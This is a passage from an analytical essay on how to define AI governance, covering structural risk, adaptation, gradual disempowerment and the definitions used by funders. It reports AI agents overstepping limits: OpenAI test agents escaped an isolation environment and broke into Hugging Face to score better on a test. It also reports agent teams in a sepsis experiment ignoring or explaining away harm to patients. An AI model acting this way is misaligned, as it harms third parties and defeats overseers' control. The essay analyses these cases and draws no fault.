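Some evaluations will serve both purposes equally, and there is no harm in counting them as both alignment and governance work. A biologist who designs a good virus test doesn't have to choose between the two fields. A funder with a separate budget for each must decide which one to use, but it could split the cost.

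The purpose test is weaker at grouping people who share expertise. Someone who designs evaluations has far more in common with an alignment researcher than with a treaty lawyer, and could probably take over the researcher's job sooner than the lawyer's. Some members of a field defined by purpose would therefore find it easier to talk to people outside it.

### Keeping safety research out

The main worry about the purpose test is that it counts nearly all safety research as AI governance. Suppose a law requires developers to make their models honest. The law will achieve little if nobody knows how to do that, so research on honesty makes a governance measure more likely to succeed. Much the same is true of almost any safety method that a law might one day require. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, a survey of governance practices, includes filtering dangerous material out of a model's training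 data, which is engineering work. Mau's later addition of AI control is a similar example. If this reasoning is correct, the institutional definition is again open to the old objection that it turns AI governance into the whole problem of making AI go well.

The reply depends on the word "mainly". A device that verifies a chip's location is valuable because it helps someone apply a rule about where chips may go. It would be almost worthless if no government, company or standards body ever made or enforced a decision differently because of it. A method for training honest models would still be valuable under that condition, because every developer who used it would have a more honest model. The method may also help a law to succeed, but that isn't the main way it does good.

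The research gave the developer a better model, but it didn't improve how the developer makes decisions. This answers the possible objection that adopting the method is itself a decision, and that companies' decisions are part of governance.

By this standard, filtering training data is safety work, though a requirement to filter it is governance. Most AI control is safety work too, since its monitors restrain a model directly. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is mostly safety work but becomes governance when auditors use it to check a company's claims.

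Information security is a harder case for this test. Securing a company's servers protects its model from theft whether or not any law requires it, so most of this work would fall outside AI governance. Yet security is on Mau's list and among the capacities in Reuel and Bucknall's grid, though they acknowledge that it overlaps with AI safety. It seems best to accept this exclusion and keep only the security that lets governance function, such as protecting the secrets that companies share with a regulator. People who think preventing theft is a central task of AI governance will see this as a reason to reject the test, or at least loosen it.

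Judging what a project "mainly" does also leaves room for abuse, because an applicant can describe almost any research as a contribution to governance. A funder can respond by asking who would use the result and for which decision. Someone developing a way to count training operations can name the European Commission and the 10^25 threshold, while most alignment researchers would have to name other engineers. This question is about how the work would do good, so the funder doesn't have to judge the applicant's sincerity, which was the problem with sorting lobbyists by motive.

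### How the five definitions fare

Four of the five definitions can include technical work with little or no change. The institutional definition covers the effort to make norms, laws and institutions good, and that effort can be technical. The chip that proves its location is not an institution, but building it for export officials is work on making an institution effective, so it can be reclassified from "unclear" to "in". Capability tests can be reclassified too when they are used to make a decision about release or compliance. Whether forecasts count still depends on who uses them.

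The influence definition sets no condition about skill, so it already covers technical work that helps establish what a powerful actor should do. It also covers the chip, on the modest assumption that getting someone to act can include making the action possible.

The Turku version of the organisational definition doesn't need to change, because it already lists technological tools among the parts of an organisation's system. The public-rules definition can still treat a measuring device as a means of enforcing a rule. But it has to include the technical choices that give a rule its content, such as which operations count towards a threshold, because without them the rule doesn't determine whom it covers.

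The non-technical definition, which Anderljung had called his favourite, is wrong as worded because it excludes an engineer who helps a regulator check a training run but includes a recruiter who hires engineers for an alignment laboratory. The simplest fix is to define AI governance as all the work of making AI go well except work that makes AI systems themselves safer or better. This definition includes the chip, the tests and the forecasts, but excludes the alignment paper.

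The drawback of this repair is that the definition would also cover the hackers who protect water utilities, in addition to the recruiters, songwriters and moral philosophers it already covered. Adding the purpose test would exclude most of these people, but the resulting definition would be very close to the institutional one.

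## Whose actions count, and harms that no single actor causes

Classifying technical work by its purpose doesn't settle whose decisions the work has to serve. The influence definition focuses on a few governments and companies, while the institutional definition includes norms and institutions throughout society. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little human direction, so perhaps governance should cover AI systems themselves as well as those who build and use them. The choice of whose actions to count matters most when serious harm occurs even though no particular actor did anything wrong.

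### Misuse, accidents and structure

People who write about AI risk often sort it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, usually with malicious intent. In an accident, a system does unintended harm that its developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Dafoe observed in 2020 that in both cases some person or group could have averted the harm with better motives, more care or more competence. Both categories also focus attention on the last moment before the harm, when someone was about to deploy or use the system.

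In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves some risks out. For example, AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable even if every system works as intended and nobody misuses one. They called the missing perspective "structural" because it concerns the situation in which people act rather than the people themselves. Taking this perspective means asking whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes competition look winner-take-all.

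Dafoe's main example of structural risk is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl. A family with a car can move to a cheaper house outside the city. Builders put up more houses there, shops follow their customers, and the council widens the road because of the traffic. All of these people act reasonably, but eventually almost nobody can get to work without driving, and persuading one family to stay in the city would not have prevented this.

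Existing institutions often deal poorly with harms that no single actor causes, because the effects are diffuse, uncertain and delayed, and people can't easily make contracts about them. For example, a homeowner can't sue a million drivers for making her commute longer the way she could sue a neighbour for flooding her garden.

Dafoe also lists climate change, strategic bombers and blitzkrieg among the engine's structural harms. Blitzkrieg is a less convincing example because identifiable leaders decided to invade their neighbours, although engines made that kind of invasion possible.

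In AI, the most familiar structural problem is a race in which developers neglect safety because they expect their competitors to. Dafoe generalised this to any value that reduces competitive performance, and called the process "value erosion". If firms that respect their customers' privacy lose to firms that don't, privacy will gradually disappear, even if every manager in the industry would prefer to keep it.

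The word "structural" can also make it too easy to excuse people. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said it suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. "Accident" doesn't suggest this when a company has deployed a product. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. The incentives created by a rival's new aircraft are part of the explanation, but they don't make Boeing blameless. Most disasters probably involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so it seems better to ask how much each contributed than to assign every disaster to a single category.

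### Changing the incentives

Structural risk looks like a serious problem for the influence definition, because if no powerful actor caused the harm, it is hard to see whom anyone should influence.

The natural reply is that someone can still change the incentives. Nobody in particular caused urban sprawl, but governments decided how much to tax petrol, where to build motorways and which land people could build on. Planners have limited sprawl around many British cities with green belts, areas around the city where they allow little new building, though critics blame green belts for making houses more expensive.

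The reply is good because the influence definition depends on who can improve the outcome, not on who is to blame. The reply also fits Dafoe's model of research, because the decision that research informs can be only distantly connected to the harm.

However, people have to understand the structure before they know whom to approach. Someone listing the key actors for the combustion engine in 1910 would have named carmakers and oil companies, but probably not the officials who decide where houses can be built. A strategist who starts with today's most powerful AI companies could make the same mistake.

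The reply is also weaker when those who could change the incentives face the same incentives. A government can tax petrol, but no government has authority over the states in an arms race. Each state might prefer that everyone slow down, yet refuse to slow down alone. The states then need an agreement and a way to verify compliance. An adviser can help persuade them, in line with the influence definition, but whether the agreement holds depends on how well its institutions work.

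### Adapting to AI that has already spread

The focus on a few actors also assumes that only a handful of organisations can build the most capable systems, as Markus Anderljung expected in 2023. He was later the senior author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which considers what to do as that number grows. The paper argues that having more developers makes it less feasible to control which systems people build and who gets them.

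Their evidence is mostly about cost. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Safeguards don't solve the problem, because some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from downloaded models, and thieves may steal a developer's private model.

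A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more people each year, and might eventually cover individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable. They concede that a rule covering only the most capable models at any given time might remain workable for longer. So the few leading developers could still be the right people to approach about new capabilities, even after older ones have spread to many others.

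The paper divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has further effects. Most proposals for advanced AI concern the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the harm at the later stages, given existing capabilities and how far they have spread.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away their passwords. Society can intervene at three points:

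- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its staff's contact details private, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage after the attempt succeeds. The company might have put some false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

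The same scheme applies to larger threats. For election manipulation, avoidance could mean making it a crime, defence could mean tools that verify genuine video, and remedy could mean rerunning the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. A hospital's backup generators are a remedy for attacks on the power grid.

Societies have to keep adapting as AI changes, and Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle. People identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. A society that can do this well is "resilient". The cycle can be slow. AI changes much faster than cigarettes, yet countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

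Adaptation also lets people keep more of a technology's benefits. A developer that removes knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students. Better defences against disease would help protect people from the terrorist without making the model less useful to the students.

One objection to adaptation is that it makes potential victims pay for risks that developers create. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments. This is a strong point against relying on adaptation alone, but it doesn't show that adaptation is useless. A government could make developers pay for it, much as some governments make polluters pay for cleaning up. A hospital also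 needs protection from a power cut even if somebody else should have prevented it.

Adaptation may come too late for some harms, especially sudden or irreversible ones. Bernardi and colleagues accept this and recommend adaptation alongside controls on capabilities. They also recommend releasing new models in stages to give others time to prepare.

If they are right, many people have a part in making AI go well, including electoral officials, hospital managers and the staff of small water utilities. This is a reason to prefer Muehlhauser's wording of the institutional definition, which could include a law that requires such utilities to protect themselves. Similarly, most people would call a rule that busy roads must have footbridges part of governing traffic, even though it doesn't change how people build or drive cars.

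### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the strongest case of harm that no single actor causes. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power or anyone intending the result.

The argument is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore people's wishes completely. If AI does nearly all of this work more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Explicit control may then weaken too, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their votes.

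Losses in one area can also worsen losses in another. Companies that earn most of their money without human workers could use that money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws might favour further automation. At each step, a manager or minister who insisted on relying on people would lose to a competitor who didn't.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar process, in which ordinary cost-benefit comparisons lead institutions to hand decisions to AI. Boards, ministries and armies might all do so because the systems seem better on average. As the systems' work gets harder for people to check, institutions may use other AI systems to audit it, which makes them rely on AI even more. The paper's suggested responses include limits on automation in high-stakes decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and agencies with the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker, much as antitrust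 agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

The danger of gradual disempowerment depends largely on whether people can keep political power after their work has lost its economic value. Pensioners' considerable influence in most democracies is somewhat encouraging, although they live in states that still depend on other people's work. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison because their governments can raise money without taxing many citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive the change if they exist beforehand, though the evidence is weak because Norway still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers.

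The argument also assumes that AI mostly replaces people. If it mainly makes them more productive, firms and governments will continue to need them.

Gradual disempowerment is a harder case for the influence definition than urban sprawl. The reply about incentives works only if a government, or somebody else, is still able and willing to change them. In gradual disempowerment, the government itself slowly loses its reasons to act for people. Someone can still change the incentives early on, for instance by limiting automation in public offices, but the longer everyone waits, the fewer people will have both the power and the motive to do so. The definition can therefore include work on this problem, but people who use its usual method of finding a pending decision and improving it may miss the danger, because no single decision looks important.

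### Norms for AI agents

AI governance can also include norms that AI agents themselves must follow, such as a rule that an agent must report a safety problem even if another agent caused it. Black's definition of regulation covers attempts to alter the behaviour of "others", and it doesn't require those others to be human.

An experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects such norms can have. It compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents were given 400 synthetic patient records and built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on another 100 records.

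The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most 1,000 dollars per patient. They couldn't achieve both. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars.

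The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. In a basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

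Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Some teams had a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change anyone's code. Some had a safety document, a specification that the manager wrote and gave to everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows each arrangement's estimated gain over the basic team for all five models combined. The last column shows what share of that gain the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

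| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The lead and the document together worked most reliably. The lead alone usually helped, though more with some models than others, and the document alone helped less consistently. Neither group chat nor having agents review one another's work was reliable, though group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

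The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The document apparently worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

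This explanation fits the sepsis task well but has weaker support in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but it knew each run's result beforehand, which might have biased it. Nobody yet knows whether other companies' models behave the same way.

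Even so, the sepsis teams are a small example of structural harm. No agent was trying to hurt patients, and each did roughly what the manager had assigned. Giving one agent responsibility and authority changed the structure and fixed the problem. This was easy to do because the researchers designed the whole team. A similar fix is much harder to apply to sprawl or gradual disempowerment, because nobody designs a whole economy.

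The experiment also shows that agents can be subject to norms without governing. People created the role of safety lead and decided what it could do. A hospital that set up its agents this way would be directing its own use of AI, so the organisational definition already covers this case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. They were apparently trying to do better on a cybersecurity test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

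One could describe this as a failure of the agents to follow norms, and OpenAI calls such incidents "misalignment", but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the company. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Wells (2026) quotes him in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

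The suit relies on general laws rather than a law specific to AI agents. Bonta alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. He is asking the court to stop the practices, order the surrender of any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

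It makes sense to direct the law at the developer. An agent has no money to pay a fine, and a court order against it would have little effect unless someone enforced it by changing the system. OpenAI can build stronger isolation, monitor its tests or cancel them. Similarly, a dog's owner should train the dog not to bite and has to pay if it bites someone.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If all the labs have this problem, the cause may be structural, with competition leading them to test powerful agents before they know how to contain them. Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Both could be right, since competition may have produced that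 culture. As with Boeing, a shared pressure doesn't excuse a company that responded to it carelessly.

The lawsuit could also give other labs a reason to improve their tests before they are sued, by making careless testing expensive for OpenAI. Congress could change labs' incentives more directly, but Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. This case is good evidence for the influence definition, because a court, a legislature and a handful of companies could do a lot about a problem that is partly structural.

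Responsibility would be harder to assign if AI agents from many companies interacted. Suppose one firm's purchasing agents and another's sales agents, all following reasonable instructions, together caused a shortage of some medicine. There might be no single developer to sue, and improving the agents on one side might not have prevented the shortage.

### Evidence for a narrow or a wide circle

How many actors AI governance should try to reach depends partly on evidence. Focusing on a few developers makes most sense if the worst harms come from the newest capabilities while only those developers have them. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern because it happened during one developer's own tests. Evidence that safeguards keep working after release, or that one lab's restraint leads others to hold back, would also support focusing on the labs.

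Restraining the leading labs will achieve much less if harms mostly come from older capabilities that thousands of people can reproduce. The falling cost of matching GPT-3 suggests that many capabilities will become this easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show how harmful they will be. A more direct test would compare countries whose people use the same models. If AI fraud is common in one country and rare in another, the difference probably comes from banks, police and public awareness rather than from the developers, so efforts to reduce fraud should involve working with banks, police and the public.

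The most useful evidence on gradual disempowerment would show whether governments and companies keep responding to people whose work they no longer need. Researchers could study towns or industries that automate early and check whether people there lose political influence along with their jobs. If they do, perfect behavior by AI developers would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment would be worth repeating with teams of agents that have different owners. A safety lead worked when one manager could give it authority over everyone's code. If a safety lead fails when another company's agents can refuse its changes, the owners will need rules they all accept.

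## How the choice of definition affects research agendas and institutions

A definition of AI governance might change what people do, or it might only describe what they were going to do anyway. If a funder adopts a narrower definition and then rejects the kind of project it used to support, the definition may have influenced the decision. If the funder had stopped supporting such projects a year earlier, the new definition probably just describes a decision it had already made. The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other, because a new government, a new belief about risk or a shortage of staff can change both the definition and the spending.

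### What the research agendas ask

Dafoe's 2018 agenda describes the central problem as devising good norms, policies and institutions for AI, but most of it covers other topics. According to the table of contents, the technical landscape takes up 19 pages, AI politics 14 and ideal governance four. Dafoe considered the technical part a foundation for the rest, and in 2018 people knew very little about what they would have to govern.

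He concentrated on extreme risks, such as a war between great powers or a totalitarian state that nobody can overthrow, because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes. The definition did not lead him to this focus. None of the agenda's headings is about how an ordinary organisation should run its own AI systems.

Sam Clarke's 2022 overview sorts the work by stage instead of subject. Strategy research looks for goals worth pursuing, and tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Other people then turn a plan into an exact proposal, argue for it and carry it out. For example, the windfall clause is one plan for weakening companies' incentive to race one another, but somebody has to draft it, persuade a company to sign it and make sure the company pays. This scheme includes the civil servants and company staff who implement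 policies, whom research agendas tend to overlook. However, Clarke covered only work motivated by concern about AI's very long-term effects.

In *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas sorts research by whether its purpose is to understand the problem, identify options or make proposals. He defines the field carefully but doesn't use the definition to decide what to include. To avoid "restrictive boundary policing", he asked only whether a piece of research helps with some part of advanced AI governance, and he included studies of other technologies that never mention AI. He estimated that he had captured at most about 70 per cent of the work, partly because much of it is unpublished. He also found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. Dafoe's agenda, published five years earlier, divided its pages in a similar way.

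The definition shaped the research agenda in *AI governance* (Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on how organisations govern their AI. The review sets aside the broader issues that states and international bodies deal with. Of the 68 articles it selected, 61 were conceptual and only three were empirical. It therefore calls for evidence on what happens inside organisations, such as how software teams can build governance into their daily work, who is responsible for what, and whether audits and ethics training have any effect. Its proposals for future research don't include forecasting AI progress or preventing an arms race.

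A more recent agenda is the call for AI governance proposals that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed in January 2026. It listed six subjects: technical AI governance, government policy, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis.

| Agenda | How it divides the work | A typical question | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|---|
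| Dafoe, 2018 | By subject | What could start an international AI race? | How organisations run their own AI |
| Clarke, 2022 | By stage | Which plan would make companies less likely to race? | Work with no long-term aim |
| *Advanced AI Governance*, 2023 | By purpose | Who could influence AI, and with which levers? | Unpublished work |
| Birkstedt and colleagues, 2023 | By theme within organisations | How can software teams build in governance? | Forecasts and international rivalry |
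| Open Philanthropy, closed 2026 | By subject | What should make a company stop scaling up a model? | Work with little bearing on catastrophes |

Clarke and Maas started from nearly the same definition, which both adapted from Open Philanthropy's, but produced quite different agendas. A definition this broad evidently lets researchers organise the field in almost any way.

Dafoe's change of wording is an even better test of whether the definition affects the research agenda. He extended "AI governance" from one of his three research areas to the whole field, which made the term about three times as broad, but he kept the same three areas and the research programme hardly changed.

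The organisational review is the strongest evidence on the other side, because its authors used their definition to decide what to read. But they worked at a school of economics, on a project funded by a Finnish government programme for AI in business. They would probably have studied companies however they had defined AI governance.

### How a large funder changed its categories

According to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Open Philanthropy has made grants for AI governance work since about 2015, when it didn't yet clearly distinguish governance from alignment. It published a definition of AI governance only around the end of 2020.

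Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, named three problems that kept him from spending money as quickly as he wanted, none of which a better definition of AI governance would have solved. Very few people had both the right skills and the funder's concern for the very long-term future. Nobody knew which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. It was also hard to define research projects that could clarify those goals and that people without this concern could carry out.

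The funder's categories became much more specific as it became less uncertain. In 2020 Muehlhauser described four kinds of grant: research into how AI might develop and which goals to pursue, work towards the few goals that already seemed sound, field-building, and training and advice for people in power. A funder might divide its budget this way before it knows what to aim for. The later call for proposals mentioned incident reporting, third-party audits and "red lines" for scaling up models.

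In a strategy essay, Open Philanthropy described what had changed since its early years: AI had improved quickly, more experts and company leaders agreed about the worst risks, experiments had begun to show misaligned behaviour, and governments had come to see AI as a matter of national power. These changes in beliefs and politics explain the new categories well enough without any change in the meaning of "governance".

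The same essay divides the funder's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity, categories that don't follow the distinction between technical work and governance. Visibility includes both tests of models and good journalism, while safeguards include both training methods and legislation. But the funder returns to the distinction when it describes its programme to applicants. Ohio State's *Event Recap*, from a 2026 session for academics, lists technical safety research, governance and policy work, and capacity building. The funder seems to find the distinction more useful for telling people where to apply than for deciding what the world needs.

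Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a change that had little to do with how AI governance is defined. It turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join, and said its mission was the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had directed over $100 million from donors other than its main backers in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

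Applicants probably noticed the closing of the governance call much more. Open Philanthropy said it wanted its staff to spend their time looking for important gaps themselves rather than waiting for applications. It still expected to spend more on AI governance in 2026. A researcher whose project fitted the definition in December could no longer apply through that call in February.

The wording of a fund's scope sometimes decides who can get money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, closed in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced a partial replacement that focuses on technical safety and AI governance, including governance after AI matches human abilities in general. For now, the new fund supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI, so a project to improve masks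 for the next pandemic would not qualify.

Even here, the wording followed from the new team seeing fewer opportunities in those fields and having little expertise in them. A scope statement like this one has consequences for applicants, but it mostly reflects what the staff feel able to judge.

### GovAI's mission

GovAI has moved from the institutional definition of AI governance towards the influence definition, without obviously changing what it does. Its earlier mission was to help "humanity" navigate the transition to advanced AI, which is the language of the institutional definition. In its *Annual Report 2023*, the mission was to shape AI's lasting impact by "helping key institutions make better decisions". A later summary on a donation site describes GovAI as helping "decision-makers" through the transition. Both later versions are much closer to the influence definition.

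The newer wording describes GovAI's work better than the older reference to humanity as a whole, because its staff write research and advice for governments and companies, and its former fellows go to work for them.

GovAI left Oxford University in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. It kept its mission and most of its research but expanded its field-building, because a nonprofit had more freedom to do this than a university institute.

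GovAI now concentrates on security threats from general-purpose AI, but also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy. Like Dafoe, it justifies this breadth by arguing that the solutions to many of these problems are intertwined. A broad definition justifies including a researcher who studies unemployment, but doesn't guarantee her much of the budget.

### Careers and courses

80,000 Hours divides the field into separate career paths by what a person is able and willing to do. Its *AI policy in the US government* explains that most federal jobs require American citizenship and many are open only to supporters of one party. Readers who dislike Washington's culture of networking and status might prefer research or technical governance.

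According to the review, implementation is also a bigger bottleneck than ideas in many cases. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. Deaths kept rising until 2022. If AI laws can fail in the same way, it is a weakness that the research agendas give so much more space to understanding the problem than to carrying out solutions.

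80,000 Hours could test whether these categories change anyone's career by showing some engineers the review of technical governance and others a general page on AI policy, then comparing how many in each group apply for policy jobs. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the category attracts engineers or whether they would have moved into policy anyway. Old names also persist in places such as the 80,000 Hours topic archive, which files 104 items under "AI policy" and has no heading for AI governance.

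University courses can be broader, because a student who takes one isn't committing to a job. Harvard Kennedy School's course DPI-685 has no prerequisites and is open to students of law, computer science, social science and policy. It covers topics from privacy and fairness to chemical and biological weapons, and it treats evaluations of AI systems "as instruments of governance in their own right". A student who takes it will probably never think of technical work as the opposite of governance, so a syllabus may influence how people use the term later, even if it reflects its teachers' views now.

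BlueDot Impact's course *AI Governance (2024-2025)* had eight units, including one on governance at frontier AI companies. Judging by their titles, none of the units was aimed at a bank's compliance officer. The course seems to have had much the same focus as BlueDot's later course, *Frontier AI Governance*, whose narrower title is more accurate.

### Sixty people or many thousands

The choice of definition most visibly affects counts of how many people work in AI governance. In 2022 Clarke guessed that about 60 people were working in the field out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals and now also certifies people in AI governance, uses the term for the work organisations do on their own AI. It surveyed more than 670 people for a 2025 report on the profession, and 77 per cent of their organisations were working on AI governance.

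Suppose every respondent came from a different organisation, and each organisation that worked on AI governance had just one person doing it. That would be

0.77 × 670 ≈ 516 people,

more than eight times Clarke's number, and this counts only the organisations in one survey. The world has a great many banks, hospitals and insurers, so a full count under the organisational definition would presumably run to many thousands.

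The two figures differ in more than the definition, because Clarke counted people by their motive as well as their work. A reader of his overview pointed out that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank he listed, shared that motive, although they produced some of the research he cited. Muehlhauser also wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the vast majority of his governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a priority. He estimated that the world had a few thousand people who were mainly longtermists. He based this on a survey in which 40 per cent of effective altruists gave the long-term future as their top cause, and on an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists. Those figures give roughly 2,600 people, so a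 field that admitted only them would have to be small.

ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, and many companies began using AI. The gap between 60 people in 2022 and thousands in 2025 therefore reflects differences in motive and definition as well as growth.

This kind of mistake could easily affect funding and career decisions. A donor who hears that thousands of people work in AI governance might decide that the field doesn't need her, even if only a few dozen of them work on treaties, the part she cares about. A law student who hears that only 60 people work in the field might conclude that there are no jobs. Both would do better to ask how many people do the specific work they have in mind.

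### Cases where the term came before the money

The clearest candidate for a new concept that led to new funding is "cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate. GovAI says that its research on this framework led to the creation of a $15 million philanthropic foundation.

GovAI benefits if people believe this account. The researchers also gave donors a set of problems to fund work on, as well as a name, and the donors may already have cared about conflict between AI systems and been looking for work to fund. Still, the term probably helped, because it is hard to set up a foundation for a subject that has no name.

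"Technical AI governance" is a similar case. A 2022 EA Forum post argued that the field needed such work, and Reuel and Bucknall defined the category in 2024. The funder later listed it first among the subjects in its call for proposals, and 80,000 Hours now has a career review for it. The definition seems to have spread from research into funding and careers.

But some of this work was funded before the name existed. In 2020 Muehlhauser was already funding research on how to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning good evidence that they will work safely, and he counted it as governance. Demand for technical skills also grew for reasons unrelated to the name. American officials needed help with export controls on chips from 2022, and European officials needed people who could test models under the AI Act.

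The name "technical AI governance" probably helped people find one another. An engineer can search for it and discover a fellowship, a reading list and a funder, which is much harder when the same jobs are scattered among compliance, security and policy. The effect is modest, but it could matter a lot in a field short of such people.

IAPP's certificate may have a stronger effect of the same kind, because employers who ask for it hire people who know what the exam covers. If the exam covers data protection law thoroughly and catastrophic risk hardly at all, companies will probably build AI governance teams with the same emphasis. Companies wanted such staff mainly because they were adopting AI and expecting regulation, so the definition didn't create the profession, but it may well influence how the profession develops.

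### The internet governance precedent

Governments had a similar argument about the internet at a UN summit in Geneva in 2003, where they couldn't agree on what "internet governance" covered. In the narrow sense, it meant managing domain names and numerical addresses, which ICANN, a California nonprofit, did under a contract with the US government. Many other governments resented this arrangement. In the broad sense, internet governance also covered matters such as spam, cybercrime and what poor countries pay to connect.

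The UN Secretary-General set up a working group of 40 people from governments, business and civil society and asked it to define internet governance, among other tasks. In 2005 the group chose the broad sense, defining internet governance as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition named governments, the private sector and civil society as the actors, "in their respective roles". At a second summit in Tunis that November, governments adopted the definition and asked the Secretary-General to convene a new Internet Governance Forum.

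The forum's participants and topics closely match the definition. All three groups can take part, and they discuss topics from cybercrime to access in poor countries. If governments had adopted the narrow definition, they would have had little reason to invite people who work on spam or the cost of connections, and the meetings might have been entirely about disputes over ICANN.

But the broad definition affected who could take part in the discussions much more than who had power. The forum can't make binding decisions, and the definition didn't shift control over domain names. The United States kept its contract with ICANN until 2016, eleven years after the Tunis summit.

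The definition also probably didn't lead to the forum's creation. The working group recommended both in the same report, and both helped governments get past a dispute over who should control the internet's addresses. Governments that couldn't agree on that could still agree on a broad definition and a place to talk. The phrase "in their respective roles" helped because it left the roles undefined, so each government could interpret them in its own way.

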